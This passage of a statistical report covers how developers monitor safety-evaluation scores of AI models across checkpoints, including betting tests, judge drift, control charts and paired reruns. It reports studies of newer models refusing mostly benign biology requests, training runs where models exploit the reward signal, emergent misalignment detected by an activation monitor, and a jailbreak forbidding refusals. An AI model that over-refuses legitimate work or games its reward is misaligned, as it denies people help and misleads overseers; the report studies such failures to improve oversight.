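Their own method doesn't require knowing the baseline mean. It runs the bets against every possible constant mean and raises an alarm only when all of them look implausible. To limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, they divide a single stake among all the starting times. Bets that start later get a smaller share, so later changes take longer to detect. When the baseline is unknown, any method with this strict guarantee has some chance of never detecting a change, because scores from a model that regressed long ago look the same as scores from one that was always that bad. Their results on detection speed apply to changes that come after a long stable period, so those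 results guarantee little for a series of 20.

### Did the model change, or the judge?

In *Who Drifted* (2026), Li uses bets to separate a change in the system from a change in the judge. The current judge regularly rescores a fixed set of human-labeled answers, called anchors. Since the answers and labels never change, the judge must have changed if the gap between its scores and the human labels changes.

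Li tested this on two public data sets of 1,498 items each, HelpSteer2 (assistant answers rated on five qualities) and TL;DR (summaries rated on four). Gemini 3.1 Pro was the judge. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and in some streams the judge changed after item 300. After every five items, the judge rescored one of 200 anchors, chosen at random. For each quality, Li ran separate bets on a rise and a fall in the gap. HelpSteer2 therefore had ten bets, and Li set the threshold at 100 to keep their total false-alarm probability to 10%.

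The judge changed in three ways. Li replaced it with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient on most qualities, or told the original model to mark more strictly, or artificially lowered its scores by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The alternatives to the e-process were a z-test on a rolling window, repeated at the 5% level after every anchor, and Page–Hinkley, a relative of the CUSUM. Li set the Page–Hinkley threshold using 60 separate streams without drift. The table gives the share of 60 runs with an alarm, and in brackets the median delay in stream items:

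| Data and method | False alarms without drift | More lenient model | Stricter instructions | Artificial shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, e-process | 3% | 97% (498) | 97% (370) | 97% (120) |
| HelpSteer2, z-test | 75% | 73% (130) | 73% (138) | 73% (40) |
| HelpSteer2, Page–Hinkley | 8% | 8% (555) | 65% (530) | 100% (295) |
| TL;DR, e-process | 3% | 83% (555) | 100% (205) | 100% (140) |
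| TL;DR, z-test | 67% | 83% (168) | 83% (72) | 83% (50) |
| TL;DR, Page–Hinkley | 3% | 40% (550) | 100% (248) | 100% (165) |

On HelpSteer2, the z-test raised an alarm before the change in 16 of the 60 runs and detected the change in the other 44 (73%). It signalled in every run, so its alarms carried little information despite its apparent speed. Li calls this test the industry default but cites no evidence. Page–Hinkley had a low false-alarm rate, but its detection rate for the more lenient model on HelpSteer2 was no higher.

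Distinguishing judge drift from system drift was less reliable than detecting drift. A second e-process tracked the scores of new items, and Li's rule attributed the drift to the judge if the anchors raised an alarm before this process did or within a set number of items afterwards. With 200 anchors and the artificial shift, the rule correctly identified the judge in all 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 55 of the 60 TL;DR runs. With 50 anchors, rescored a quarter as often, it wrongly identified the system in 48 of the HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of the TL;DR runs, because the distorted scores triggered the new-item alarm first.

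The paper's proof covers only the mistake of attributing a score change to the judge when the judge hasn't changed. It doesn't support the guarantee claimed in the conclusion, that judge drift is rarely attributed to the system. The rule also attributes the change to the judge when both have changed, so that result doesn't rule out a change in the system. On a safety benchmark, it should lead to rescoring the answers with a stable judge.

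Li's single-author study tested quality ratings, not safety verdicts. Two false alarms in 60 runs is a rate of 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 1% to 11%, so the assurance that the rate is below 10% comes mainly from the proof. All the runs also reused saved judge scores, which made the baseline gap exact by construction. A live judge can score the same answer differently each time, so the gap would have to be estimated, which is one of the main practical difficulties of betting methods.

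### A series of twenty checkpoints

Each of Li's streams contained 240 anchor scores, far more than a developer gets by plotting one violation rate per checkpoint. The next table compares calculated figures for each method with 20 checkpoints of 400 prompts each. The shared shift refers to the earlier example of a judge whose strictness varies independently from run to run, moving the violation rate by 0.5 percentage points.

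| Method | Chance of a false alarm in 20 checkpoints | Mean checkpoints to detect a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| p-chart, alarm at 17 | 7% with binomial noise, 28% with the shared shift | 2.3 with binomial noise |
| Beta-binomial limit, alarm at 21 | 3% with the shared shift | 7 with the shared shift |
| Single bet, *p*₀ = 2%, threshold 20 | at most 5% in either case | 6 |
| Single bet, *p*₀ = 2.5%, threshold 20 | at most 5% in either case | 9 |
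| E-detector, *p*₀ = 2%, threshold 400 | at most 5% in either case | 10 |

If the noise is binomial, the p-chart detects a doubling more than twice as fast as the single bet. With the shared shift, the bet is about as fast as a beta-binomial limit and doesn't require an estimate of the shift's size. The 5% bound on the bet's chance of a false alarm covers an unlimited number of checkpoints, so the actual chance over 20 checkpoints is lower, and with binomial noise it is well under 1%.

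The bet against 2% assumes that the developer knows the baseline mean. An estimate from eight runs of 400 prompts has a standard error of 0.25 percentage points, even without a shared shift. If the true rate is 2.25% and the developer bets against 2%, the wealth tends to grow even though the model hasn't changed, and a false alarm comes after roughly 55 checkpoints. Betting against 2.5%, two standard errors above the estimate, protects against this, but detecting a doubling of the rate then takes nine checkpoints instead of six.

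Betting on each of the 400 answers in a run detects a change much faster. If each violation doubles the wealth and each safe answer reduces it by about 2%, a single run with 16 violations multiplies it by 24, which is enough for an alarm. But the false-alarm guarantee then assumes that every answer has at most a 2% chance of being unsafe, given all the answers before it. A judge who is stricter for a whole run breaks that assumption. With the shared shift, the wealth is multiplied by an average of about 8 per run instead of 1, even when the model hasn't changed, so the guarantee no longer holds.

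Betting on whole runs has the same weakness on a longer timescale. If the judge stays strict for several weeks, a high score makes another one more likely, so the expected score is no longer *p*₀. Xie notes that exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering is equally likely, is hard to justify for deployed language models because users react to earlier answers and the tools around the model change. A fixed benchmark avoids both problems, but successive checkpoints of one training run may still resemble each other.

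Rank methods and the bootstrap assume that all scores come from one distribution, so a model that becomes safer breaks the assumption just as a less safe one does. A test that bets on a rise keeps its false-alarm guarantee as long as the expected rate is no higher than *p*₀. But it loses money while the model is better than the baseline, and it won't detect a later return to the old level.

To monitor the violation rate itself, a developer with only 20 checkpoints should use a chart based on measured noise, and use the run-level bet only when that noise is poorly understood. Betting is better suited to anchors, because rescoring 200 labelled answers at each of 20 checkpoints yields 4,000 verdicts. With anchors, a shift shared by all the verdicts at one checkpoint is what the developer wants to detect. The anchor set should contain many unsafe and borderline answers, since a judge can become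 much more lenient without changing its verdict on a polite refusal.

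## How should a chart be run when every version is meant to differ from the last?

A factory tries to make every part the same, so any lasting change in its measurements is unwelcome. A model developer changes the model on purpose, sometimes to change how it answers harmful prompts, and so has to decide which changes in the violation rate count as ordinary.

Requiring an unchanged rate would be too strict, because two versions almost never have exactly the same underlying rate, and a large enough benchmark will detect the difference even if it doesn't matter. Kübler and colleagues found that a drop in accuracy of 0.3 percentage points was statistically significant with about 20,000 questions. They note that a compressed model can be useful despite a small loss of accuracy.

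A more practical rule is to call a version in control if its rate exceeds the baseline by no more than a tolerance chosen in advance. Suppose the baseline is 2% and the developer will accept 2.5%. On the 400-prompt benchmark, a version at 2.5% has an expected count of 10, so the three-sigma limit is 19.4 and the chart alarms at 20. The chance of catching a doubling of the baseline rate to 4% at the first checkpoint is 18%, compared with 43% for the alarm at 17 used without a tolerance. With 4,000 prompts and the same tolerance, the chance would be 99%.

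### Fixed, moving and reset baselines

A fixed baseline always uses the scores from which the developer first calculated the limits. A moving baseline uses the most recent scores, such as those of the last eight versions. With a reset baseline, the developer starts again each time they accept a version, using scores from several new runs of that version.

Suppose each version is scored on 400 prompts and the violation rate rises by 0.1 percentage points with each version, from 2% to 4% over 20 versions. Each step adds 0.4 expected violations, which is a seventh of the violation count's standard deviation at the start. The table gives the approximate calculated chance of at least one alarm in those 20 versions. Each p-chart limit is calculated from eight scores, and the reset baseline assumes that the developer accepts every version.

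| Baseline | Rate stays at 2% | Rate rises slowly to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12% | 93% |
| Moving, last eight versions | 13% | 35% |
| Reset at each accepted version | 13% | 17% |

With a reset baseline, the chart is hardly more likely to raise an alarm during the slow decline than when scores are stable. Yet developers often compare versions this way. Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each described a slight decline from the previous model. The RLOps survey by Zhang and colleagues describes accepted versions as the reference for later evaluations.

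A fixed baseline, by contrast, can flag changes the developer has already accepted. If the developer relaxes refusals on medical questions, reads the new answers and accepts a violation rate of 3%, a fixed chart with its alarm at 17 will flag about one in ten later versions even if nothing else changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) describes a fundamental trade-off in which fixed baselines flag legitimate learning and adaptive ones can miss slow harmful change.

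A developer can avoid much of this trade-off by comparing each candidate with both the last accepted version and a fixed older one. The first comparison tests the latest change. The second, with a tolerance for the total rise since the older version, catches small increases that add up. When the developer accepts a higher rate on purpose, it should record the reason and the new tolerance, so that later versions don't use up that tolerance unnoticed.

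Both baselines need new scores if the judge changes. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer judge models on essay marking. In all five pairs, the newer judge's severity differed from the older one's by more than chance would explain, and in four, its agreement with human markers also changed. A judge that marks essays more strictly after an update may well label answers more strictly in safety evaluations too, though the tasks are different.

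The way the developer picks the accepted version can also bias a reset baseline. Suppose five checkpoints all have a true violation rate of 2% and the developer accepts the one with the fewest violations. Its count will average about 4.9 instead of the expected 8. A p-chart limit based on 4.9 would trigger an alarm at 12 violations, which an unchanged model reaches in 11% of runs. The developer should therefore rerun the accepted version and leave the score that got it accepted out of the new baseline. Zhang and colleagues mention a similar problem in a system called VACE, whose paper acknowledges selection effects from reusing the same validation data.

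The expected score may change during a training run, so the baseline can be a curve. The software in *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) compares a model's error on held-out text with that of a reference run at the same training step. It stops training after three consecutive evaluations more than 5% above the reference, because a single evaluation is noisy. It also does not subtract scores based on different numbers of examples, which would be a sensible safeguard on a safety chart. Comparison with a reference curve would also work for a violation rate that normally falls during safety training, provided the developer has scored enough earlier runs to know how much the curve varies.

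### Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other

Neighbouring checkpoints of one training run share nearly all their training, so if one has a slightly high violation rate, the next probably does too. Run rules are especially sensitive to this correlation because they count several similar scores as separate evidence.

If the scores are normal and consecutive scores have a correlation of 0.5, a score falls on the same side of the mean as the previous one two-thirds of the time instead of half. The chance that eight given consecutive scores all fall on one side rises from 0.78% to about 7%, and the in-control average run length (ARL) of the run-of-eight rule drops from 255 to about 45 (calculated).

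Alwan, Champ and Maragah (1994), in *Study of Average Run Length for Supplementary Runs Rules*, simulated how this kind of correlation affects run rules on individuals charts, with the spread estimated both from moving ranges and from the ordinary standard deviation. The choice of estimate matters because, at a correlation of 0.5, moving ranges give only 71% of the true standard deviation. The upper three-sigma limit is then only 2.1 true standard deviations above the mean, and the probability that a single score causes a false alarm rises from 0.135% to 1.7% (calculated). With the correct standard deviation, it would stay at 0.135%, although false alarms would tend to cluster.

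Averaging over checkpoints doesn't avoid the problem. At the same correlation, the standard deviation of an EWMA with λ = 0.2 is 53% larger than the usual formula gives. A limit meant to be 2.94 standard deviations above the mean is therefore only 1.92 actual standard deviations above it.

More precise evaluations strengthen the correlation between successive scores. Suppose the underlying rate wanders during training with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points and a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours. Independent rerun noise of 0.55 points in each evaluation lowers the correlation between scores to 0.36. Running every prompt four times halves the rerun noise and raises the correlation to 0.61.

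A developer can estimate the correlation between neighbouring checkpoints' scores by scoring saved checkpoints from one run, but an estimate from 25 scores has a standard error of about 0.2. It is simpler to chart fewer checkpoints. If each score depends on the past only through the one before it, and neighbouring scores have a correlation of 0.5, charting every third checkpoint lowers the correlation between successive charted scores to 0.125.

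Run rules also work poorly with a reset baseline. If the developer accepts a new version after every three candidates, no baseline lasts long enough for eight scores to fall on one side of it. A single-score limit is the natural choice for that chart, and a CUSUM works better on the chart with the fixed baseline.

### Twenty benchmarks at once

Developers usually run many safety benchmarks on each checkpoint. With 20 independent benchmarks and one-sided three-sigma limits, the chance of at least one false alarm per checkpoint is

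1 − 0.99865²⁰ = 2.7%,

or one every 37 checkpoints on average. Manufacturers face the same problem on a larger scale. Bzik (2024), a statistician writing for the standards organisation ASTM International, gives the example of a plant that charts 40 measurements on nine batches a day. With limits on both sides, the plant would get nearly one false alarm a day.

Bzik recommends wider limits, a combined chart, or both. Another option is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged results that are false alarms. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. With 20 benchmarks and a target of 5%, it compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, and so on up to 5%. It then flags the result with the largest p-value within its threshold, along with all those with smaller p-values.

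The next table compares these methods using figures calculated for 20 independent benchmarks with normal noise. The last two columns give the chance of an alarm at the first checkpoint after a regression, with the size of the regression measured in standard deviations of each benchmark's noise.

| Method | False alarm per checkpoint | One benchmark worsens by three | All 20 worsen by one |
|---|---|---|---|
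| Separate limits at 3 | 2.7% | 51% | 37% |
| Separate limits at 3.82 | 0.135% | 21% | 5% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 0.135% | 0.135% | 21% | 5% |
| Average of all 20, limit at 3 | 0.135% | 1% | 93% |

Averaging works very well when a change affects every benchmark, but it nearly always misses a regression confined to one. Kübler and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated three ways to combine tests. Their pooled test, which treats all the questions as one data set, worked best when performance declined on every task. Their max-drop test, which uses only the task with the strongest evidence of a decline, worked best when one task was affected. Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of all the tasks, came between the two.

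The choice of test can change the conclusion about a real model. For one compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the other two gave about 0.013. In four comparisons where the researchers reran the original model or changed only the software or hardware, none of the three tests gave a p-value below 0.56. Four comparisons are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

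Controlling the false discovery rate is little help in deciding whether to hold a release. If nothing has regressed, every flag is false, and a 5% target still allows a false alarm at one checkpoint in 20. If one checkpoint in 50 has a real regression and the procedure always finds it, about 71% of the checkpoints it flags would be false alarms, even though the procedure works as designed.

The method is more useful for finding which of many individual prompts changed. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models before and after training on individual questions, with 32 attempts per question from each checkpoint. Across 4,848 comparisons, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% target flagged 32 changes, all in coding. An uncorrected 5% threshold could have produced up to about 240 false findings on average. According to the paper, an unflagged question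 may still have changed by a small amount.

Bzik's suggestion to keep a combined chart alongside individual charts with wider limits makes the most sense for release decisions. Charting the average with a limit at 3 and the separate scores with limits at 3.82 gives a false-alarm rate of at most 0.27%, and together the charts can detect both kinds of regression in the table.

The combined limit has to come from the measured variation of the average, because benchmarks that share a judge are not independent. If their scores have a correlation of 0.3, averaging reduces the noise much less than the formula for independent scores implies, and a limit based on that formula would raise a false alarm at 12% of checkpoints. Bzik notes that correlated measurements often signal together because they share a cause, so when many benchmarks worsen at once, the judge and the test harness are the first things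 to check.

### How many alarms are real?

If a fraction *r* of checkpoints have regressed, the chart catches a fraction *d* of them and the false-alarm probability is *a*, the share of alarms that are real is

*rd*/[*rd* + (1 − *r*)*a*].

Suppose 5% of checkpoints have regressed and the chart catches half of them. The table below shows the calculated shares, with a second column for a developer whose training rarely harms safety.

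| False-alarm probability | 5% of checkpoints regressed | 1% regressed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135% (normal noise, one chart) | 95% | 79% |
| 1.4% (100 prompts, 0.5% rate, alarm at 3) | 65% | 27% |
| 2.7% (20 charts with normal noise) | 50% | 16% |

Baudin (2024) warns in *True And False Alarms in Quality Control* that the share of alarms caused by real faults falls as a factory improves, because real faults become rarer while false alarms stay as frequent. Eventually people stop believing the alarms. A developer whose safety training gets more reliable should expect the same.

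Published detection results can look better than they would in practice. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on narrow data sets, some of which made the models behave badly on unrelated questions. Their monitor reads a model's internal activations at each checkpoint and predicts how often it will give misaligned answers. On 468 checkpoints, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. Because 217 of the 468 were dangerous, about 98% of the alarms were real. With the same error rates, only 72% of alarms would be real if 5% of checkpoints were dangerous, and 33% if 1% were. The 468 checkpoints also came from only 36 training runs, so they provide less evidence than 468 independent tests would.

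The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If 5% of checkpoints have double the usual violation rate on the 400-prompt benchmark, lowering the alarm threshold from 17 violations to 14 adds about 28 needless investigations per 1,000 checkpoints and catches 15 more regressions at the first checkpoint. This is worthwhile if a missed regression does more than about twice as much harm as a needless investigation. Lowering the threshold further, to 12, adds about 73 needless investigations and catches only seven or eight more regressions, so a missed regression would have to do about ten times as much harm. If only 1% of checkpoints regress, the required ratios rise to about 10 and 50.

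These ratios favour a lower threshold for a release candidate than for a checkpoint in the middle of training. A missed regression in a release candidate reaches users, whereas one in the middle of training may show up at the next evaluation. A needless investigation might take a few days' work in either case. It also makes people a little less likely to take the next alarm seriously, an effect that is harder to measure.

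### What release gates have shown so far

A release gate is an automated check that a version must pass before release. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) followed a marketing assistant built on language models through 38 evaluation runs and more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. The gate applied fixed thresholds to five measures, including a safety pass rate of at least 95%. It held any version that missed a threshold and rejected any that fell below 70% of the required level.

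The gate passed 36 runs and rejected the first two, both because only half of the answers that needed sources cited any. Removing the safety score from the gate would not have changed any decision. Runs with the same number of tests always had the same safety score; for example, it was 97% in all nine runs with 59 tests and all nine with 86. Either the assistant's safety never changed or the tests were too insensitive to detect a change, so the study provides no estimate of the noise in safety scores.

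The study also shows why a test set should stay fixed. The task success rate fell significantly as Maiorano's set grew from 59 to 133 tests. Maiorano attributes the fall to harder tests, which is plausible, but the assistant was also changing. Reporting the original 59 tests separately in every run would have helped to show whether the new tests or changes to the assistant caused the fall.

*LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), a companion paper, compares each candidate with the latest baseline. Its gate rejected versions of a customer-support system from which Maiorano had deliberately removed safety instructions. In those versions, the share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one set of support tickets and 93 on the other. Any reasonable threshold would catch such large drops, so the test gives little evidence about small regressions or false alarms.

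No published study seems to have measured how often run rules raise false alarms on real safety scores from successive checkpoints. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest evidence, from software that stops a training run when its evaluation score falls twice in a row. The rule is meant to catch models that have learned to exploit the reward signal instead of improving. It stopped 99% of runs with this problem and only 1.5% of healthy ones, but all the runs were simulated, and the healthy ones were designed to keep improving until the end.

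The same rule would often raise false alarms on a safety score that holds steady. With independent noise, two successive declines occur after eight evaluations on average, and about half the time they occur within six (calculated). Waiting for three successive declines raises the average to 30 evaluations. Comparing each score with a baseline, as the Western Electric rules do, avoids most of these false alarms.

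Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested control charts on real training checkpoints from image models. The models learned from synthetic images with known properties, so Kakati could tell when a model became worse at representing them. Kakati applied CUSUM, EWMA and Page–Hinkley tests to 11 signals that developers can track without knowing those properties, such as the training loss. Even the best combinations of test and signal, picked after seeing the results, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the decline in only 9 of 26 cases, and they also raised alarms in some runs without a decline. Most of the signals kept improving while the models got worse, so a better chart would probably not have helped much. A developer who charts a convenient substitute for the violation rate could have the same problem.

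Measuring the false-alarm rate of run rules directly would take many benchmark runs. Under normal noise, all four Western Electric rules together give a false alarm every 92 scores on average. Estimating that average with a standard error of about 25% would take 16 false alarms, or roughly 1,500 runs of the benchmark on an unchanged model. Those runs would capture only rerun noise. Including the variation between checkpoints would take about 1,500 different checkpoints with no real regression among them.

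## How can an alarm be checked?

An alarm can come from chance, a change in the judge or test harness, or a model that has become less safe. Rerunning both versions usually shows which. If the new version still looks worse, a prompt-by-prompt comparison tests whether the difference is larger than noise.

### Rerunning both versions

The developer should first rerun the whole benchmark on the new version, with newly generated answers. On the 400-prompt benchmark with an alarm at 17 violations, an unchanged model averages 17.7 violations in the runs that raise a false alarm but only 8 in a fresh run. This is because the alarm selects runs in which chance pushed the count up, and the rerun is not selected in this way. The same selection exaggerates real regressions. If the violation rate has doubled, the expected count is 16, but the runs that raise an alarm average about 20, so only the rerun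 gives a fair estimate of the regression's size.

Steiner (1999), in *Confirmation sample control charts*, designed charts that require a second sample before they signal. He stresses that the second sample must be new and independent, because measuring the first one again would keep whatever was unusual about it. For a language model, having the judge rescore the saved answers is a repeat measurement. It can show that the judge is inconsistent, but not whether the model's answers were unusual by chance.

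Rerunning only the prompts that newly failed is also misleading. Suppose ten prompts passed with the old version and failed with the new one, but each has a 40% chance of failing with either version. Rerunning the new version on those ten would give about four failures. This looks like a confirmed regression when compared with the old version's saved run, which has no failures on those prompts, but rerunning the old version would also give about four.

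The next step is therefore to rerun the old version on all the prompts, using the same harness and judge. The paper *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* kept each comparison within a single computing job because separate runs of the same model did not agree exactly.

| New version, rerun | Old version, rerun | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Back near 8 | Near 8 | Chance, or a fault in the first run only |
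| Still high | Also high | A change in the judge, harness or hardware |
| Still high | Near 8 | A difference between the models |

Without the second rerun, a judge that had become stricter would produce two high scores in a row, and the developer would blame the model. Rescoring labelled anchor answers can then show whether a change in the judge caused the alarm.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar's 1947 test compares two proportions measured on the same items, using only the items whose result changed. Kübler and colleagues adapted it to language models, in an exact form that tests only for a decline.

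If prompt *i* has the same probability *p*ᵢ of an unsafe answer under both versions, the chance that it passes with the old version and fails with the new one is (1 − *p*ᵢ)*p*ᵢ. The opposite change has the same chance, *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ). So if nothing has changed, a label that flips is equally likely to flip either way, however vulnerable the prompt is. Prompts with the same label in both runs give no evidence about the direction of change.

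Let *b* be the number of newly failing prompts and *c* the number of newly passing ones. If the flips are independent, *b* behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin. The p-value is the chance of at least *b* heads:

p = Σ C(*b* + *c*, *k*)/2^(*b* + *c*), summed from *k* = *b* to *b* + *c*,

where C(*b* + *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the flips.

Suppose the reruns give 8 violations for the old version and 18 for the new one. Four prompts fail with both, 14 newly fail and 4 newly pass. If each of the 18 changed prompts were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 14 new failures would be 4,048/262,144, or 0.015. A z-test that ignores the pairing gives 0.023, but it relies on a normal approximation. The exact unpaired test gives 0.035.

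The same totals can provide stronger or weaker evidence, depending on how many prompts fail with both versions:

| Unsafe with both | Newly failing | Newly passing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 14 | 4 | 0.015 |
| 0 | 18 | 8 | 0.038 |

The test should use the rerun of the new version, not the run that raised the alarm. If the developer reuses the alarming run, the p-value will fall below 0.05 about half the time even when the model hasn't changed. This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally vulnerable.

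The test also assumes that prompts flip independently, but prompts built from the same template tend to flip together. If 10 of the 14 newly failing prompts use the same jailbreak story, they may amount to a single piece of evidence. Treating those 10 as one coin toss with a weight of ten raises the p-value from 0.015 to 0.32.

### When pairing helps

If the versions are equally safe, the variance of the difference between their counts is about *b* + *c*. The unpaired formula gives roughly *b* + *c* plus twice the number of prompts that fail with both versions. Pairing therefore helps most when the same prompts fail every time. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, a model gets half the questions right and 10% of results flip, so pairing cuts the variance to a fifth of the unpaired value. In the worked case, pairing cuts the variance from about 25 to 18, which shrinks the standard error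 by only 15%.

A long baseline can be more informative than a paired comparison with one earlier run. On the fixed set with 20 vulnerable prompts, a single run has a rerun variance of 4.8. The difference between one new run and one old run therefore has a variance of 9.6, or a standard deviation of 3.1 violations, so a rise of six violations is 1.9 standard deviations. Comparing the new run with the average of eight old runs reduces the variance to 5.4 and the standard deviation to 2.3, which makes the same rise 2.6 standard deviations. This advantage disappears if the judge or harness has changed since the baseline, and a side-by-side rerun is then the only fair comparison.

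Running both versions four times each combines the advantages and reduces the standard deviation of the difference between their averages to 1.5 violations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging repeated runs can therefore make such comparisons much more sensitive.

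When each prompt is run several times, it has a share of unsafe answers instead of a single label, so McNemar's test no longer applies. Kübler and colleagues recommend a permutation test for these scores. The developer randomly swaps the two versions' results within each prompt, repeats this many times, and counts how often the difference between versions is at least as large as the observed difference.

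### What paired tests have found

Kübler and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.1 in more efficient configurations, most of which store numbers with fewer bits. They also tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with many of its weights removed. They used 25,282 questions, or 20,282 for the 70B model, from six benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge, maths and instruction-following.

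Their four reruns of the 8B model, some with different software or hardware, raised no false alarms. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of results flipped, but this didn't trigger an alarm because nearly equal numbers flipped in each direction. In simulations with no decline, all three of their methods for combining benchmarks had false positive rates at or below the intended 5%, apart from simulation error.

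Many flips do not by themselves indicate a decline. Two compressed versions of the 8B model each flipped about 9% of results. In one, 1,095 answers became wrong and 1,106 became right, so accuracy did not decline. In the other, 1,241 became wrong and 1,042 became right, a decline with a p-value of 0.00002. An unpaired z-test on the second version would give a p-value of about 0.04.

The drop of 0.3 percentage points reported as significant came from the 70B model with part of its working memory stored in 8-bit numbers. In that model, 453 answers changed from right to wrong and 395 from wrong to right. The pooled p-value is 0.025, whereas an unpaired test would give about 0.28. The paper says such drops can be "confidently attributed" to real degradation, which seems too strong. Its main results cover 13 compressed models, and even if none had really declined, at least one pooled p-value this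 low would appear about a quarter of the time. The paper flags a model if any of three tests gives a p-value below 5%, which guarantees only that the false-positive rate is at most 15%.

All of these comparisons concern accuracy after a change in how a model runs, not safety after further training. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to safety labels, though again after a change in serving. The models it studied route each word through a few of many "expert" subnetworks, and it tested whether using fewer experts weakens refusals. With a jailbreak that forbids refusing, using fewer experts changed one Qwen model's answers from safe to harmful on 101 of 472 harmful requests, and from harmful to safe on about 14. Accuracy on a standard exam benchmark fell by less than two points.

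The unmodified models were also rerun four times. Across 84 comparisons, the share of harmful answers never moved by more than 2.75 percentage points. In one rerun, 12 answers flipped one way and 4 the other, which gives a one-sided p-value of 0.04 even though the model had not changed. One such result is unremarkable among so many reruns, but a developer who saw only that one could easily have mistaken it for a real change.

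Potraghloo and colleagues had two annotators label the pairs of answers on which the judge's verdict had flipped for two of the models. The annotators did not know which configuration had produced each answer. For one model, the judge's verdicts showed a rise of 6.6 points, but the annotators' labels showed a rise of 2.5 points when counting only clearly harmful answers, which was not statistically significant. Reading the flipped pairs takes little time and shows whether the new violations are serious.

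*RefusalBench* (2026) put 141 biology research prompts to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 five times each. Between 4.5 and 4.6, three answers changed in each direction. Between 4.6 and 4.7, the majority verdict changed from answering to refusing on 23 prompts and from refusing to answering on none. If both directions were equally likely, all 23 changes would be toward refusal about once in eight million comparisons. But 21 of the 23 prompts were benign, so most of the new refusals were of legitimate requests. The paper also applies McNemar's test to the individual answers, which counts the 23 prompts as 112 changed pairs. The 23 prompts are the fairer count because repeated answers to one prompt are not independent.

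### Which prompts changed?

A small change in the average score can hide large gains and losses on individual questions. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) had two pairs of open models answer 2,000 exam questions ten times each. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. By Cacioli's measure, 306 questions improved and 254 got worse, and half of these changed by nine or more answers out of ten. From Llama 3 to 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points and 21% of questions changed, though other counts in the paper imply 30%. Llama 3.1 got worse at physics but improved in the other three subjects, and Qwen 3 got worse at law. An average safety score could similarly hold steady while scores in one policy area fall.

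Cacioli's measure is the Reliable Change Index, which psychologists use to judge whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error. It divides the change in a question's score by the standard error of the difference and flags results beyond 1.96. Its weakness here is the use of one standard error for all 2,000 questions. More than half the questions were always right or always wrong under both versions, which makes the typical noise look small, so a change of two answers in ten was enough to be flagged. A question that both versions answer correctly half the time would change by at least that much in 50% of comparisons (calculated).

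The problem would be worse on a safety benchmark, where most prompts never fail. With 380 prompts that never fail and 20 that fail 40% of the time, a change of one answer in ten would be enough for the index to flag a prompt, and it would flag about 16 of the 20 vulnerable prompts in an unchanged model. A developer should instead test each prompt against its own noise and correct for the number of prompts tested. The largest changes in Cacioli's data, of nine answers in ten, are still very unlikely to be noise.

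The study also shows that a single answer per prompt reveals little. When Cacioli compared the Llama versions using one greedy answer per question, 42% of the questions that the index flagged showed no change. A quarter of the questions that did flip were within the index's noise range.

Knowing in advance which prompts a new version is likely to get wrong would save work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, tested signals that might predict this in five updates of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The signals included the models' confidence in their answers and how far the update had shifted the probabilities of particular words. No signal worked best for every task and update.

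Among multiple-choice exam questions the old model had answered correctly, ranking by the new model's confidence rated a question that regressed as riskier than one that didn't 82% to 85% of the time. Including questions the old model had got wrong lowered the figure to between 59% and 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Other signals were often more useful for code and harder maths. The labels came from one greedy answer per version, so some of the regressions were probably noise that no signal could predict. None of the tasks concerned safety, but the results give a developer no reason to skip the full set of prompts.

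### When the rerun does not confirm the alarm

A low count on the rerun makes a regression less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose one checkpoint in 50 has a 4% violation rate, double the usual rate. After an alarm at 17 or more violations, the chance that the rate has doubled is about 72%. If the rerun gives 10 violations, that chance falls only to about 46%, because a model with a 4% rate produces a count like that fairly often. Requiring the rerun to reach 17 again would be a poor test, since a model with a 4% rate falls short 57% of the time.

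More runs can show whether the violation rate has doubled. Over three fresh runs, the expected total is 24 violations at the old rate and 48 at the doubled rate. With a cut-off at 35, the developer would reach the wrong conclusion about 2% of the time in either case. The developer should choose the number of runs and the cut-off before seeing the results, because someone who keeps rerunning the evaluation will eventually get an acceptable score by chance.

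Requiring confirmation also changes the chart's error rates, as the calculated figures for the 400-prompt benchmark show:

| Rule | False-alarm probability | Chance of catching a doubled rate | Unchanged checkpoints that need a rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One count of 17 or more | 0.34% | 43% | none |
| 17 or more, twice | 0.001% | 19% | 0.34% |
| 14 or more, twice | 0.11% | 53% | 3.3% |
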